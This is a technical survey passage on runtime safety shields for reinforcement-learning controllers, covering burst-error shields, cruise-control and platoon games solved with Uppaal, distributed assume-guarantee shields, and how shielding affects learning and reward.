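| 2-stabilizing shield | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The older shield keeps sending 01 long after the controller has recovered. The burst-error shield builds a new set of possible states at every violation, even when violations come close together, so it returns control at step 5. Bloem and colleagues had already mentioned a small change to their construction that restarts the count of $k$ steps at each violation.

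Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on 27 specifications. The older shields already handled bursts on 13 of them, so the new method made a difference on the other 14. Its effect on synthesis time varied a lot. For one specification, the time fell from 3,993 seconds to 473. For another, it rose from 6 seconds to 24 minutes and the shield grew from 753 to 27,338 states, although the older shield already handled bursts.

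### Learned controllers and repeated mistakes

Assuming that faults are transient is reasonable for a programmed controller with timers, where a disturbance might corrupt one value in memory. The assumption probably fits a learned policy poorly. Bloem and colleagues do not test this, so the objection is based only on how policies choose actions.

The assumption requires correct behaviour after the fault. But a policy that always picks the action with the highest expected reward will repeat an unsafe action every time it reaches a state where training has valued that action highest. The shield may return control properly each time and have to take it back soon afterwards. A guarantee for bursts of errors would fit this behaviour better than one for a single fault.

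The unsafe choice can also have a cause other than a corrupted clock. Many policies have no internal clock or location and choose each action from the current state alone. If that state includes whether the light is on and for how long, the policy's next decision already reflects the shield's correction, so the shield can return control immediately without realigning anything. A policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network, can have a memory that no longer matches the machine's state, but that memory is a long list of numbers, and a copy of the specification with one wrong clock value is unlikely to describe it.

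*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes "recovery-based shielding" for learned policies, where recovery means that a backup policy takes over before a violation, not that control returns after one. The method trains a task policy to maximise reward and the backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the requirement. At each step $t$, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the task policy's action goes ahead and the backup policy makes all later decisions. If this probability is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$, the shield lets the action through. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

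The shield repeats this test at every step, so it needs no assumptions about the task policy's internal state. Control returns to the task policy as soon as it proposes an action with low enough risk. If the thresholds add up to at most $\epsilon$, the backup policy is good enough from the start and the risk test is correct, then the probability of never violating the requirement is at least $1-\epsilon$. In four of the test tasks, the required probability was between 0.95 and 0.99. This guarantee holds from the beginning of training only if the transition probabilities of the environment are known. Otherwise the shield has to estimate the risk from experience.

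Goodall and Belardinelli also warn that a task policy can get stuck on unsafe actions with high rewards if the shield lets some of them through early in training. Their learning rule therefore gives every action that fails the risk test a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. This discourages the policy from proposing such actions, which no recovery guarantee for a finished controller can do.

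Their requirements count time in steps. In one test, based on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule has 31 states, whereas a timed automaton could measure the same limit with one clock.

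## Building shields for a platoon of cars

A platoon is a line of cars in which each car automatically follows the one ahead as closely as safety permits. The shield has to enforce a rule about distance, which the clocks of a timed automaton cannot measure. Bloem and colleagues nevertheless tested their timed shields on a platoon. They started from a two-car game that Kim Larsen, Marius Mikučionis and Jakob Taankvist published in 2015. In that game, the cars make decisions only once a second, and their speeds and the gap between them are stored as whole numbers.

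### The two-car game

The two cars are Ego, the follower, and Front, the leader. Ego is the player that needs a safe strategy, and Front is the opponent. Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control*, the web page that accompanies the game, describes the order of play. In every round:

1. Ego chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s².
2. Front chooses one of the same three values.
3. One second passes, and the model updates both speeds and the gap.

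Ego must choose without knowing what Front will do, so Front can always pick the response that is worst for Ego. Both cars can drive forward at up to 20 m/s and reverse at up to 10 m/s. Ego's distance sensor has a range of 200 m. If Front moves out of range, the sensor no longer detects it, and a car may later reappear at the 200 m limit.

The safety rule requires the gap to always be more than 5 m. It sets no upper limit, so a follower that stays parked or drives backwards obeys it. The game therefore has a second objective, to keep the gap as small as possible without breaking the rule.

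### Whole numbers beside a clock

The clock in this model only times the rounds. The physical quantities are integer variables, which keep their values while the clock runs and change at the end of each second. If $v_E$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of Ego and Front, $a_E$ and $a_F$ their accelerations and $d$ the gap, the update is

$$v_E'=v_E+a_E,\qquad v_F'=v_F+a_F,\qquad d'=d+\frac{(v_F-v_E)+(v_F'-v_E')}{2}.$$

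Each second, the gap changes by the average of the speed differences at the start and end of that second. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, and Front brakes while Ego holds its speed. The speed difference goes from 0 to −2 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 1 m to 59 m.

This calculation is exact at whole seconds because acceleration is constant within a round, so the speed difference changes linearly and its average is the midpoint of its start and end values. The two accelerations also differ by an even number, so dividing by 2 never leaves a fraction. Researchers at Aalborg University plotted the integer values against a continuous simulation and found that they agree at every whole second.

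The gap can dip slightly between whole seconds. This happens when Ego is closing in at 2 m/s, then brakes while Front accelerates. The gap is half a metre smaller after half a second and returns to its starting value by the end of the second. These accelerations allow no larger dip. A whole-number gap above 5 m is at least 6 m, so the rule also holds between decisions. For systems where checking this by hand is impractical, *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) uses a numerical method that also guarantees safety between decisions.

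Integer variables with a limited range do not make the game undecidable, because an engineer could in principle replace each combination of values with a separate location. Every acceleration is even, so a car that starts at an even speed always has one of 16 speeds, from −10 to 20. With gaps from 6 to 200 m, this gives

$$16\cdot16\cdot195=49{,}920$$

combinations, which a solver can handle. The actual strategy table is larger, probably because it also distinguishes the accelerations currently in force. Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2022), in *Algebraically Explainable Controllers*, count 295,615 states for a version with these speed limits and this sensor range.

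The game also includes the controller's decision interval. Each choice fixes the acceleration for a full second, so the shield blocks any choice that the controller could not correct in time.

### Solving the game with Uppaal Stratego

The 2015 study used Uppaal Stratego, a tool for the method that David and colleagues applied to their deadline example. In this method, Uppaal-Tiga computes the safe options and reinforcement learning chooses among them. According to Ashok and colleagues, the tool first removes the probabilities from the model. Front may choose its acceleration at random, for example, but only the set of possible choices matters for safety. Once Uppaal-Tiga has solved the resulting game, Stratego restores the probabilities and learns which of the permitted accelerations minimise an expected cost. Even poor learning can't make the result unsafe, because every permitted acceleration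 is safe.

The cost can be any quantity that a simulation can record. In the cruise game, it is the gap added up over 100 seconds. To calculate it, the model includes continuous versions of the gap and the speeds. These only record what happens in a run, and the game solver ignores them.

Aalborg University first checked what happens without a strategy. The model checker found runs that break the 5-metre rule, and simulations showed that they are common. If Ego picks its accelerations at random, the probability of a violation within 100 seconds is between 0.85 and 0.86, and most of the risk comes at the start. Random driving is a low standard, so this figure shows only that the game is not trivially safe.

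Uppaal-Tiga then solved the game and found a strategy guaranteed to keep the gap above 5 m. The gap stayed above 5 m in all ten simulated runs of this strategy. With random choices among the safe accelerations, the average gap after 100 seconds was 138 m, compared with 24 m after learning. The 138 m is probably an underestimate, because the recorded gap stops growing once Front leaves the sensor's range. Learning also narrowed the difference between the two cars' speeds, from a range of −22 to 30 m/s under random safe choices to a range of −4 to 4 m/s.

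### How large the gap has to be

The strategy's decisions are simple enough to check by hand. Unless a paper is named, the gaps in this part are hand calculations from the update rule, not published results. First, suppose that Front can brake to a stop but cannot reverse.

Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and Ego wants to hold its speed for the next second. In the worst case Front starts braking now and doesn't stop until it reaches a standstill. Ego can respond only at its next decision, and from then on its best option is to brake as well:

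| Seconds | Front's speed | Ego's speed | Change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 18 | 20 | −1 m |
| 2 to 10 | 18 to 0 | 20 to 2 | −2 m each, −18 m in total |
| 11 | 0 | 2 to 0 | −1 m |

The gap shrinks by 20 m and must still be more than 5 m at the end, so holding speed is safe only if the gap starts at more than 25 m. At exactly 25 m, a shield has to make Ego brake, even though the cars are still moving at the same speed.

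Accelerating requires a larger gap. With both cars at 18 m/s, suppose Ego accelerates just as Front begins to brake. After one second Ego is at 20 m/s and Front at 16 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 2 m. Both cars then brake for 8 seconds, and the gap shrinks by another 32 m because Ego stays 4 m/s faster. Front has now stopped, but Ego is still moving at 4 m/s and needs another 2 seconds and 4 m to stop. In total the gap shrinks by 38 m, so accelerating is safe only if the gap is more than 43 m.

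Letting the cars reverse makes the required gaps larger. Front can now brake for another 5 seconds, until it is moving backwards at 10 m/s, and Ego, which is always slightly behind, has to reverse too. Holding speed adds 2 m to the required gap for each extra second, and accelerating adds 4 m.

| Situation | Safe gap if Front can only stop | Safe gap if Front can reverse at 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
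| Both at 18 m/s, Ego brakes | more than 5 m | more than 5 m |
| Both at 18 m/s, Ego holds its speed | more than 23 m | more than 33 m |
| Both at 18 m/s, Ego accelerates | more than 43 m | more than 63 m |
| Both at 20 m/s, Ego holds its speed | more than 25 m | more than 35 m |

The right-hand column also requires that Ego can reverse as fast as Front. If only Front could reverse, no gap would be safe, because Front could keep reversing until it hit Ego. The figures that apply to the 2020 experiments depend on the leader's lowest speed. The 2015 model sets it at −10 m/s, while Bloem and colleagues describe the dangerous case as a leader that brakes to a stop.

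One formula covers all these cases. Let $u_E$ and $u_F$ be the amounts by which the two speeds exceed the lowest speed the model allows. If Ego is at least as fast as Front and chooses the acceleration $a$, the choice is safe when

$$d-5>u_E+\frac a2+\frac{(u_E+a)^2-u_F^2}{4}.$$

The first two terms on the right are the distance Ego covers during the one second it has committed to. The fraction is the difference between the two braking distances after that. All distances are relative to a point moving at the lowest speed.

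The formula also explains a curve that Aalborg University obtained from the solver. When Ego is closing in, the smallest safe gap for each speed difference grows with the square of that difference. If Ego is faster by $r$ and brakes immediately, the gap shrinks by at least $r^2/4$ metres, with the minimum reached when Front is already at its lowest speed. For $r=10$, that minimum is 25 m. But if Ego is travelling at 20 m/s and Front at 10 m/s, with reversing allowed, the gap shrinks by 125 m for the same speed difference. A shield that received only the speed difference would therefore need much larger gaps than one that received both speeds.

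This also helps explain the average gap of 24 m after learning. With reversing allowed, Ego can keep that gap while matching the leader's speed only up to 8 m/s. A leader that changes speed at random seldom drives fast for long. If the leader cruised at 20 m/s, Ego would have to stay at least 36 m behind.

Jüngermann and colleagues reason the same way, using the area between the two cars' speed curves to derive a condition for accelerating. One version of their condition gives the same losses of 38 m and 58 m. Their simplified version comes out 2 m higher, which they describe as a slight offset in the constant. The extra 2 m seem to come from counting a triangle under Ego's speed curve as a full rectangle. The error is on the safe side, but small mistakes are easy to make even in a short derivation, which is a good reason to let a solver compute the shield.

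### A flaw at the edge of the sensor's range

The solver's result can only be as good as the model. Jüngermann and colleagues noticed that, under the original settings, the shield let both cars drive at full speed about 150 m apart but made Ego slow down when the gap approached 200 m.

The cause was the way cars disappear and reappear. A leader driving at 20 m/s can leave the sensor's range, and a moment later a new car can appear at 200 m, reversing at 10 m/s. In effect, the leader's speed has changed by 30 m/s almost instantly. If Ego is travelling at 20 m/s, it needs 15 seconds to match the new speed, and the gap shrinks by 225 m in that time, which is more than the 200 m available. Even at 18 m/s, the gap would shrink by 196 m, leaving only 4 m.

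The strategy was correct for the game as written, but the behaviour is useless on a road. Jüngermann and colleagues removed it by changing the constants. One version limits reversing to 6 m/s and extends the sensor range to 250 m. Another keeps the reversing limit at 10 m/s and extends the sensor range to 300 m. The required distances are about 174 m and 230 m respectively, both within sensor range.

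### From a table of millions of rows to a few questions

Such flaws are hard to find because nobody can read the solver's output. Ashok and colleagues report that the learned strategy for the cruise game, in a version with stronger safety guarantees, is a list of 5,931,154 entries. The strategy also has to fit on the car's small control computer.

They convert the list into a decision tree, a set of nested questions such as "is the gap at most 40 m?" that lead to an action. The tree has 2,713 nodes and represents the strategy exactly. Ordinary decision-tree learning methods give each group of states the action that suits most of them, which would be dangerous here. Ashok and colleagues permit an action only if it is safe in every state in the group.

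The same principle allows smaller trees. If two neighbouring groups both permit braking but only one also permits holding speed, the merged group permits only braking. The result is still safe but more restrictive. Two rounds of merging cut the tree from 2,713 to 1,267 nodes, and the accumulated gap rose from 2,627 to 4,240.

Taking this too far makes the follower useless again. Jüngermann and colleagues found a tree with only 3 nodes by selecting one safe action for each state, but it simply made the car brake until it reached its lowest speed. A much better way to shrink the tree is to base its questions, or predicates, on the motion of the cars, for example on the time until Front reaches its lowest speed. Ashok and colleagues built a tree with 25 nodes by hand this way. Jüngermann and colleagues later obtained one with only 5 questions, using a method that fits curved boundaries to the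 solver's data. This tree keeps every safe action, so it could serve as an emergency braking system that leaves a human driver free to choose among them.

### From two cars to ten

Bloem and colleagues extended the game to platoons of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cars and trained a separate controller for each size. The environment drives the leading car, and the controller chooses the accelerations of all the followers. With nine followers, the controller chooses among $3^9=19{,}683$ combinations of accelerations every second.

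Each shield is local, meaning it covers one follower. Bloem and colleagues computed the shields with Uppaal-Tiga from the 2015 models and placed them after the controller. Each shield needs only its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars. If the controller selects an unsafe acceleration for the fourth car, only that car's shield has to intervene.

A central shield, which would cover the whole platoon with one strategy, is infeasible because there are too many states. If each car has 16 possible speeds and each gap has 199 possible values, two cars have about 51,000 combinations. Each additional car multiplies this number by $16\cdot199=3{,}184$, so three cars have about 162 million combinations and ten cars have about $5\cdot10^{32}$.

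A central shield would be less restrictive than local shields, if one could be built. A local shield has to treat the car ahead as an opponent that may brake at any moment, even if the same controller drives both cars. A central shield could make all the followers brake in the same second, which would keep the gaps between them constant. In the whole-number model, followers that always accelerate and brake together are safe 6 m apart at any speed.

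Suppose a platoon of ten cars is travelling at 20 m/s behind a leader that may reverse. Under local shields, each of the nine gaps must be at least 36 m for the followers to hold their speed, or 324 m in total. A central shield would need 36 m behind the leader but only 6 m between each follower and the next, or 84 m in total. It would also need instant and reliable communication among all the cars, and a lost message at a gap of 6 m could cause a crash. The learned controller in the 2020 study coordinates the followers, but the local shields cannot take advantage of this, which may be one reason why shielded platoons earned lower rewards in some of the tests.

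### Why a local shield may not exist

Unlike Ego in the two-car game, every follower in a platoon except the last has a car behind it that might hit it. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) show in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that this risk can make a local shield impossible.

The platoon has the same accelerations and speed limits as the 2015 game, but each gap must stay above 0 and below 200 m. Because of the upper limit, a shield may also have to force a car to speed up. For example, if two cars are standing still, the follower may stay still for another second only if the gap is below 180 m. Otherwise the leader could accelerate to 20 m/s and pull too far ahead before the follower reached the same speed.

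When two cars touch, both become "damaged" and come to a halt that no controller can influence. A car in the middle of the platoon cannot stop the car behind from running into it. If that happens, it can no longer control its distance from the car ahead, which may, for instance, reverse into it. The opponent in the game can therefore always force a violation, and the solver reports that no shield exists for this car. A rear-facing sensor doesn't help, because the car could detect a collision from behind but not prevent it.

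Brorholt and colleagues compute each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. Human drivers rely on the same assumption. The assumption is justified here because the car behind has its own shield, which guarantees that it will not hit the car in front.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Proofs that combine assumptions and guarantees in this way can easily become circular. Suppose car A's shield guarantees that A behaves correctly only if car B does, and car B's shield guarantees that B behaves correctly only if car A does. If both cars misbehave at the same moment, neither guarantee is violated, because each depended on an assumption that was false.

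Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by putting the cars in order. They number them from the back, so that car 1 is the last in the line and car $n$ is the leader, which has no shield. Let $\phi_i$ be the requirement that the gap between car $i$ and the car ahead stays within its limits. The shield of car $i$ may rely only on the requirements of cars with lower numbers:

- Car 1 has nobody behind it and relies on nothing.
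- Car 2 relies on car 1 not to hit it.
- Car 3 relies on cars 1 and 2, and so on up to car $n-1$.

No shield relies on the car ahead, even though most of the danger comes from it. A follower can protect itself by keeping its distance, so the game can treat the car ahead as an opponent. The follower has no defence against a car behind, so it needs an assumption about how that car behaves.

In general form, the rule requires the following condition for every $i$:

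$$\bigl(\mathcal T_{\nabla^*[\phi_1\cap\dots\cap\phi_{i-1}]}\bigr)^i\models_{\nabla_i}\phi_i .$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the model of the whole system. The subscript means that $\nabla^*$, the most permissive shield for the earlier requirements, has removed every action that could lead to a violation of them. The superscript $i$ reduces the model to what car $i$ can observe. The condition is that the local shield $\nabla_i$ must enforce $\phi_i$ in this reduced model. If it holds for every car, the local shields together enforce all the requirements. Brorholt and colleagues call the combination a distributed shield. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because the designer has already decided which car is responsible for which requirement.

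The proof follows the order of the cars. The first shield works without assumptions. The second works in any system where the first requirement holds, which the first shield ensures, and each later shield relies on the earlier ones in the same way. Adding a later shield cannot break an earlier guarantee, because combining shields can only remove behaviour. The rule also requires that the combined shields always leave at least one joint action, which holds in the platoon because each shield restricts only its own car's acceleration.

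When Brorholt and colleagues reduce the model to one agent's observations, they treat an observation as safe only if every complete state that fits it is safe. For example, two agents might each control one switch and observe only their own, with the rule that both switches must never be on together. An agent that sees its switch on may be in a safe state, because the other switch may be off. If both agents counted the observation as safe for that reason, both could switch on. Requiring every matching state to be safe makes no difference in the platoon, because each car can observe the gap it is responsible for.

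The rule doesn't specify which requirements to choose or how to order them, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them an art. In their second example, a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, the original requirement is that no tank may overflow and that the last two, which supply the consumers, may not run dry. A local shield for tank 9 cannot guarantee this, because the tank's one external supplier can't meet the highest possible demand and the tanks that feed tank 9 might be empty. The designer therefore has to strengthen the requirement so that no tank may run dry. Tanks 1 to 3 then rely on no other tanks, tanks 4 and 5 rely on the first three, and so on down to the consumers. Computing all the shields for the plant took less than a second.

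### What the shields cost to compute

Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches on a platoon of three cars, two of which have a controller:

| Limit on the gap | Central shield | Distributed shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% complete | 6.5 seconds |
| 50 m | 78 minutes | 3 seconds |

If the computation in the top row had continued at the same rate, it would have taken more than 400 hours. Lowering the limit to 50 m shrank the model from about 162 million combinations of speeds and gaps to about 10 million. That made it possible to compute a central shield, but doing so still took about 1,500 times as long as computing the distributed one.

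The time needed to build the distributed shield doesn't depend on the length of the platoon. All the followers have the same limits and the same kind of observations, and the assumption about the car behind removes the one difference between a car in the middle and a car at the end. One local shield therefore works for all of them once its variables are renamed. Brorholt and colleagues built a local shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine followers in a platoon of ten cars.

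## What the shield costs the learned controller

A follower with a shield has to leave room for emergencies that almost never happen. In the 2020 platoon experiment, the leading car picks one of three accelerations every second, each with equal probability. To stop from 20 m/s without a pause, it has to brake ten times in a row, which has a probability of $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049. The shield still makes the follower leave enough room for this. Interference means the actions that a shield changes or forbids, together with the resulting loss of performance.

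### How to measure interference

The most direct measure is a count of interventions. If the controller chooses the action $a_t$ and the machine executes $a'_t$, the intervention rate over $N$ decisions is

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a'_t\ne a_t],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each decision that the shield changed and 0 for every other.

Counting the shield's interventions works well for a platoon that decides once a second. When outputs can come at any moment, the count depends on what is treated as one intervention. Suppose the light-switch controller sends *off* at time 2.5 and the shield switches the light off at time 3. An engineer could count this as two interventions (a blocked output and an added one) or as one (a change of timing). Neither count shows that the light stayed on for an extra 0.5 time units, so it makes sense to also measure how long the shield and the controller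 disagree.

Reward is the measure that matters most to the controller's user. The loss is the average return without the shield minus the average return with it. A crash ends an unshielded run early and cuts off all later reward, which can make the shield look better or worse depending on how the comparison treats short runs. The result also depends on whether both figures come from the same trained controller or two different ones.

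A pre-shield never replaces an action, so its intervention rate is always zero. It interferes by removing options. If $A$ is the set of all actions and $A_s(s)$ the set of safe ones in state $s$, the share removed is $1-|A_s(s)|/|A|$. A follower that may only brake has lost two of its three options. For continuous actions, such as setting the thrust of a rotor, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the average volume of the safe set over an episode by the set's volume when the machine is at its target.

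These measures can give conflicting results. A cautious controller may lose options it would never have used, without losing any reward. A controller that drives right up to the safety limit may trigger many interventions and still earn more reward than one that stays far from it.

### The 2020 platoon experiment

Bloem and colleagues used an off-the-shelf learning program to show that their shields work with a learner that does not use timed automata. For a platoon with $n$ followers, the neural network takes $2n+1$ inputs, the gaps between the cars and the speed of each car. Its hidden layers have 16 units each, and it has one output for each of the $3^n$ joint choices of acceleration. With nine followers, the network has 19 inputs and 19,683 outputs.

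At every time unit, the agent receives a reward based on the distances between the cars, measured on a logarithmic scale. The reward is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the cars are closer together, but it is −1 if any gap is 5 m or less, or 200 m or more. Training episodes start from random but safe distances and speeds and last 2,000 time units, unless a gap falls below 5 m or exceeds 200 m first.

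The learning curves, each averaged over 20 training runs, show considerably higher rewards without a shield than with one. Bloem and colleagues attribute this to the leader's random driving, which makes hard braking from full speed so unlikely that the agent does well by ignoring it.

They then tested the trained controllers without a shield, with a shield added only for execution, and with a shield in both training and execution:

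| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Mean time without a shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield in execution | Reward, shield in training and execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The shielded platoons had no crashes, and all their runs lasted the full 2,000 time units. The shield's 5 m rule explains the absence of crashes, but it sets no upper limit on the gap, so it does not explain why no shielded training episode ended with a gap above 200 m.

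Bloem and colleagues report 10,000 simulations in the table's caption and 1,000 in the text, but only 1,000 fits the data. The unshielded controller for two cars crashed 703 times. If there had been 10,000 runs, the other 9,297 would have lasted 2,000 time units each, and the mean time would be at least 1,859, but the table gives 1,133. With 1,000 runs, the 297 without a crash contribute 594 to the mean, so the 703 that crashed must have lasted about 767 time units on average, which is plausible. The controller therefore crashed in 70% of its runs rather than 7%, and the unshielded controller for ten cars crashed in 98%.

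### Reward per time unit

Going by total reward, the shield appears to improve performance for two, eight and ten cars. For ten cars the reward rises from 170 to 608. But the unshielded platoon of ten drove for only 544 time units on average, and the shielded one for 2,000. Dividing each reward by the mean time gives a different picture:

| Cars | No shield | Shield in execution | Change | Shield in training and execution |
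| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | −31% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.34 | −36% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.31 | −3% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −3% | 0.17 |

Adding a shield to the finished controller lowered the reward per time unit in every row, by about a third for platoons of two and four cars and by very little for longer ones. This rate shows how closely the cars followed one another while they were still driving, whereas the total reward accounts for the driving lost to a crash.

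The rates also show that the crash penalty was a weak deterrent. The two-car controller earned a reward of 0.66 per time unit, so it could make up the penalty of 1 in less than two time units. The reward for the rest of the episode was a larger loss, but a learner discounts rewards more the further away they are.

The six-car row is the easiest to interpret because the unshielded controller never crashed in 1,000 runs and all the runs were equally long. Adding the shield during execution lowered its reward by 3%, from 638 to 617. This drop comes from interference alone, since the shield corrected driving that had caused no crashes. The controller trained under the shield earned only 375, 41% less than the unshielded one.

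The differences between rows mean less. Bloem and colleagues suspect that the controller for each number of cars settled in a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve although much better ones exist. A thousand simulations measure one controller accurately, but they do not show what a second training run would have produced. However, the controller trained under the shield earned less in all five rows than the one that received its shield afterwards, by 22% to 44%. If neither method were better, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five rows favouring the later shield. Bloem and colleagues ask for more experiments on this point.

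### The opposite result in 2023

By contrast, agents that trained under the shield did better in the 2023 comparison by Brorholt and colleagues. One of the five tasks was the cruise-control game with a single follower. Brorholt and colleagues built the shields by sampling rather than by solving the game exactly, but both groups of agents used the same shields.

After 12,000 training episodes, the cruise-control agent trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, which was 39% lower than the 11,371 for an agent whose shield was added after training. The added shield intervened 13.50 times on average. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to conflict between this shield and a policy learned without it. For the bouncing ball, training under the shield also produced a visibly simpler policy, because the agent never had to learn what to do in unsafe states.

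Part of the loss might come from a poor choice of replacement. When the shield rejects accelerating, both braking and holding the speed may be safe, and in the basic version the shield picks between them at random. Brorholt and colleagues tried three other rules and used another 4,000 episodes to optimise the choice:

| Agent | Cost | Interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shield added later, random replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
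| Shield added later, replacement that minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shield added later, replacement that minimises cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added later, replacement the agent ranks highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Shield active during training | 6,912 | not applicable |

The paper gives the change in cost for the agent's own ranking as −1.1%, but the sign is wrong because 11,493 is 1.1% higher than 11,371.

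The best of these rules reduced the cost by 603 units, less than a seventh of the 4,459-unit difference between the two kinds of agent. Most of the loss must therefore come from the decisions the shield did not change. An agent that learned to drive without a shield approaches the car ahead in ways that work well only if it can keep driving that way. This may also explain why the agent's own ranking did not help, since it estimated each action's value as if no shield would interfere later.

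Of the four rules, the one with the fewest interventions had the highest cost, and the one with the most had the lowest. A follower that stays close to the safety limit reaches it more often. Tuning the shield only to reduce interventions would have made this car follow at a greater distance.

### Replacing an action or offering only safe ones

During training, the shield in the 2020 study replaced unsafe actions after the agent had chosen them, whereas the shield in the 2023 study removed them from the list the agent chose from. Offering only safe actions might simply be the better way to train.

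Krasowski and colleagues tested this directly. Their main task was to keep a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, stable at a target position despite random disturbances. They compared three methods, all based on the same set of safe states:

- Replacement executes a randomly chosen safe action whenever the agent's action is unsafe.
- Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.
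- Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten random starting points for each. None of the shielded agents violated the safety rule, while the unshielded ones still did so after training had levelled off. On average, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and had the lowest intervention rate. The comparison of rates with masking is unreliable, because the rate for masking rises with the number of safe options, while the rates for replacement and projection rise with the number of corrections.

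So masking is not always the better way to train, but the quadrotor result may not carry over to cars with three accelerations. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a masking method that maps the full range of actions into a box inside the safe set. The box must have the same centre as the full range, so it can leave out many safe actions. With only three possible accelerations, the mask can allow exactly the safe ones.

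On the quadrotor, replacement also has the advantage of choosing safe actions at random, so the agent tries the whole safe set, whereas projection keeps sending it to the edge of that set. A follower with three options benefits less, because at the safety limit braking is often the only safe option.

### Which action the learner gets credit for

The rule for recording a corrected action also affects training. Krasowski and colleagues compared four such rules:

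| Name | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | the agent's choice | the reward earned |
| Adaption penalty | the agent's choice | the reward earned, with a penalty for the correction |
| Safe action | the executed action | the reward earned |
| Both | each action, in a separate record | with the penalty for the agent's choice, without it for the executed action |

Training with the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection. These agents outperformed the average of the unshielded agents, so training under a shield that replaces actions need not reduce performance. Recording the executed action, alone or in addition, made agents perform worse with replacement and seemed to help only with projection.

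A closer look at Q-learning suggests why the executed action can be a poor choice. This method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After earning a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

If the program records only executed actions, the estimates for unsafe actions are never corrected directly. One of them may happen to be far too high, and the maximum then passes the error on to earlier states. Masking avoids this by taking the maximum over only the safe actions in $s'$. Recording executed actions causes a different problem for some other algorithms, which need data from the agent's current policy, because the shield's choices don't come from that policy.

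Bloem and colleagues do not state which action their program recorded. They describe the learner as a deep Q-network but list an actor and a critic, which belong to a different family of methods. Their stated reward contains no penalty for a correction by the shield. Because no gap ever falls to 5 m under the shield, the agent never receives the one signal that it is driving too close, which an agent trained without a shield does receive.

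### Other explanations for the conflict

The size of the action space makes this problem worse for long platoons. Suppose each of nine followers is at a distance where holding and braking are safe but accelerating is not. A random joint action then has a probability of $(2/3)^9$, or about 2.6%, of needing no correction, so early in training the platoon would almost always execute a different action from the one the agent chose. An episode of 2,000 decisions can also cover at most about a tenth of the 19,683 joint actions, and the network has to compute the values of all of them from the 16 units of its last hidden layer.

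However, this can't be the whole explanation. With two cars there is only one follower and the network has three outputs, yet the controller trained under the shield still earned 34% less than the one with a shield added later.

The distances the agent encounters in training may also matter. Random safe driving in the two-car game led to an average gap of 138 m, so a shielded agent early in training may spend much of a 2,000-unit episode far behind the leader. Without a shield, an agent at that stage soon crashes and starts a new episode at a random distance, so it gets more practice at close range.

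The logarithmic reward adds to this effect. Closing a gap from 100 m to 99 m changes the reward about a tenth as much as closing it from 10 m to 9 m, so a distant follower has little incentive to catch up. When the controller minimises the distance itself, as in the original cruise-control game, a metre counts the same at any range.

The missing penalty and the drift to long distances look like the best explanations, because both apply to two cars as well as ten, but there is no direct evidence for either. Repeating the two-car experiment with a penalty for corrections, and again with a list of safe actions, would show whether either change closes the gap. Until someone does this, the 2020 figures are an early result for one learner and one reward, and do not show that shields in general harm training. The 2023 result has stronger support because it covers five tasks, with ten repetitions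 of each training run, and the effect is in the same direction in every task.

### Ten cars, trained one after another

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues returned to the platoon of ten cars, this time giving each follower a shield that offers only safe actions. The cost of an episode is the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds. Dividing it by 900 (nine gaps times 100 seconds) gives the average gap.

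Brorholt and colleagues first trained a single policy that picks a joint action for all nine followers, as in 2020 but with the learning method of Uppaal Stratego. It did only slightly better than followers that choose at random among their safe accelerations, and more training did not improve it. They attribute this to the large number of states and joint actions. This supports the idea that the size of the action space also limited learning in the long platoons in 2020, since the same problem appeared here with a shield that masks unsafe actions instead of replacing them.

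Their alternative is to train the cars one after another, which they call cascading learning. It requires an order in which no car's experience depends on a car that has yet to learn. In the platoon, that order runs from front to back:

1. The car directly behind the leader trains first. It reacts only to the leader, which the environment drives.
2. With its policy fixed, the second follower trains behind it.
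3. Each further car trains behind cars that have already finished learning.

This works only because the shields keep each car from being affected by the cars behind it. Without shields, a car could be hit from behind, so its experience would depend on a car that has not yet trained, and no suitable training order would exist. Brorholt and colleagues prove that, with shields, each car meets the same distribution of situations in training as in the finished platoon.

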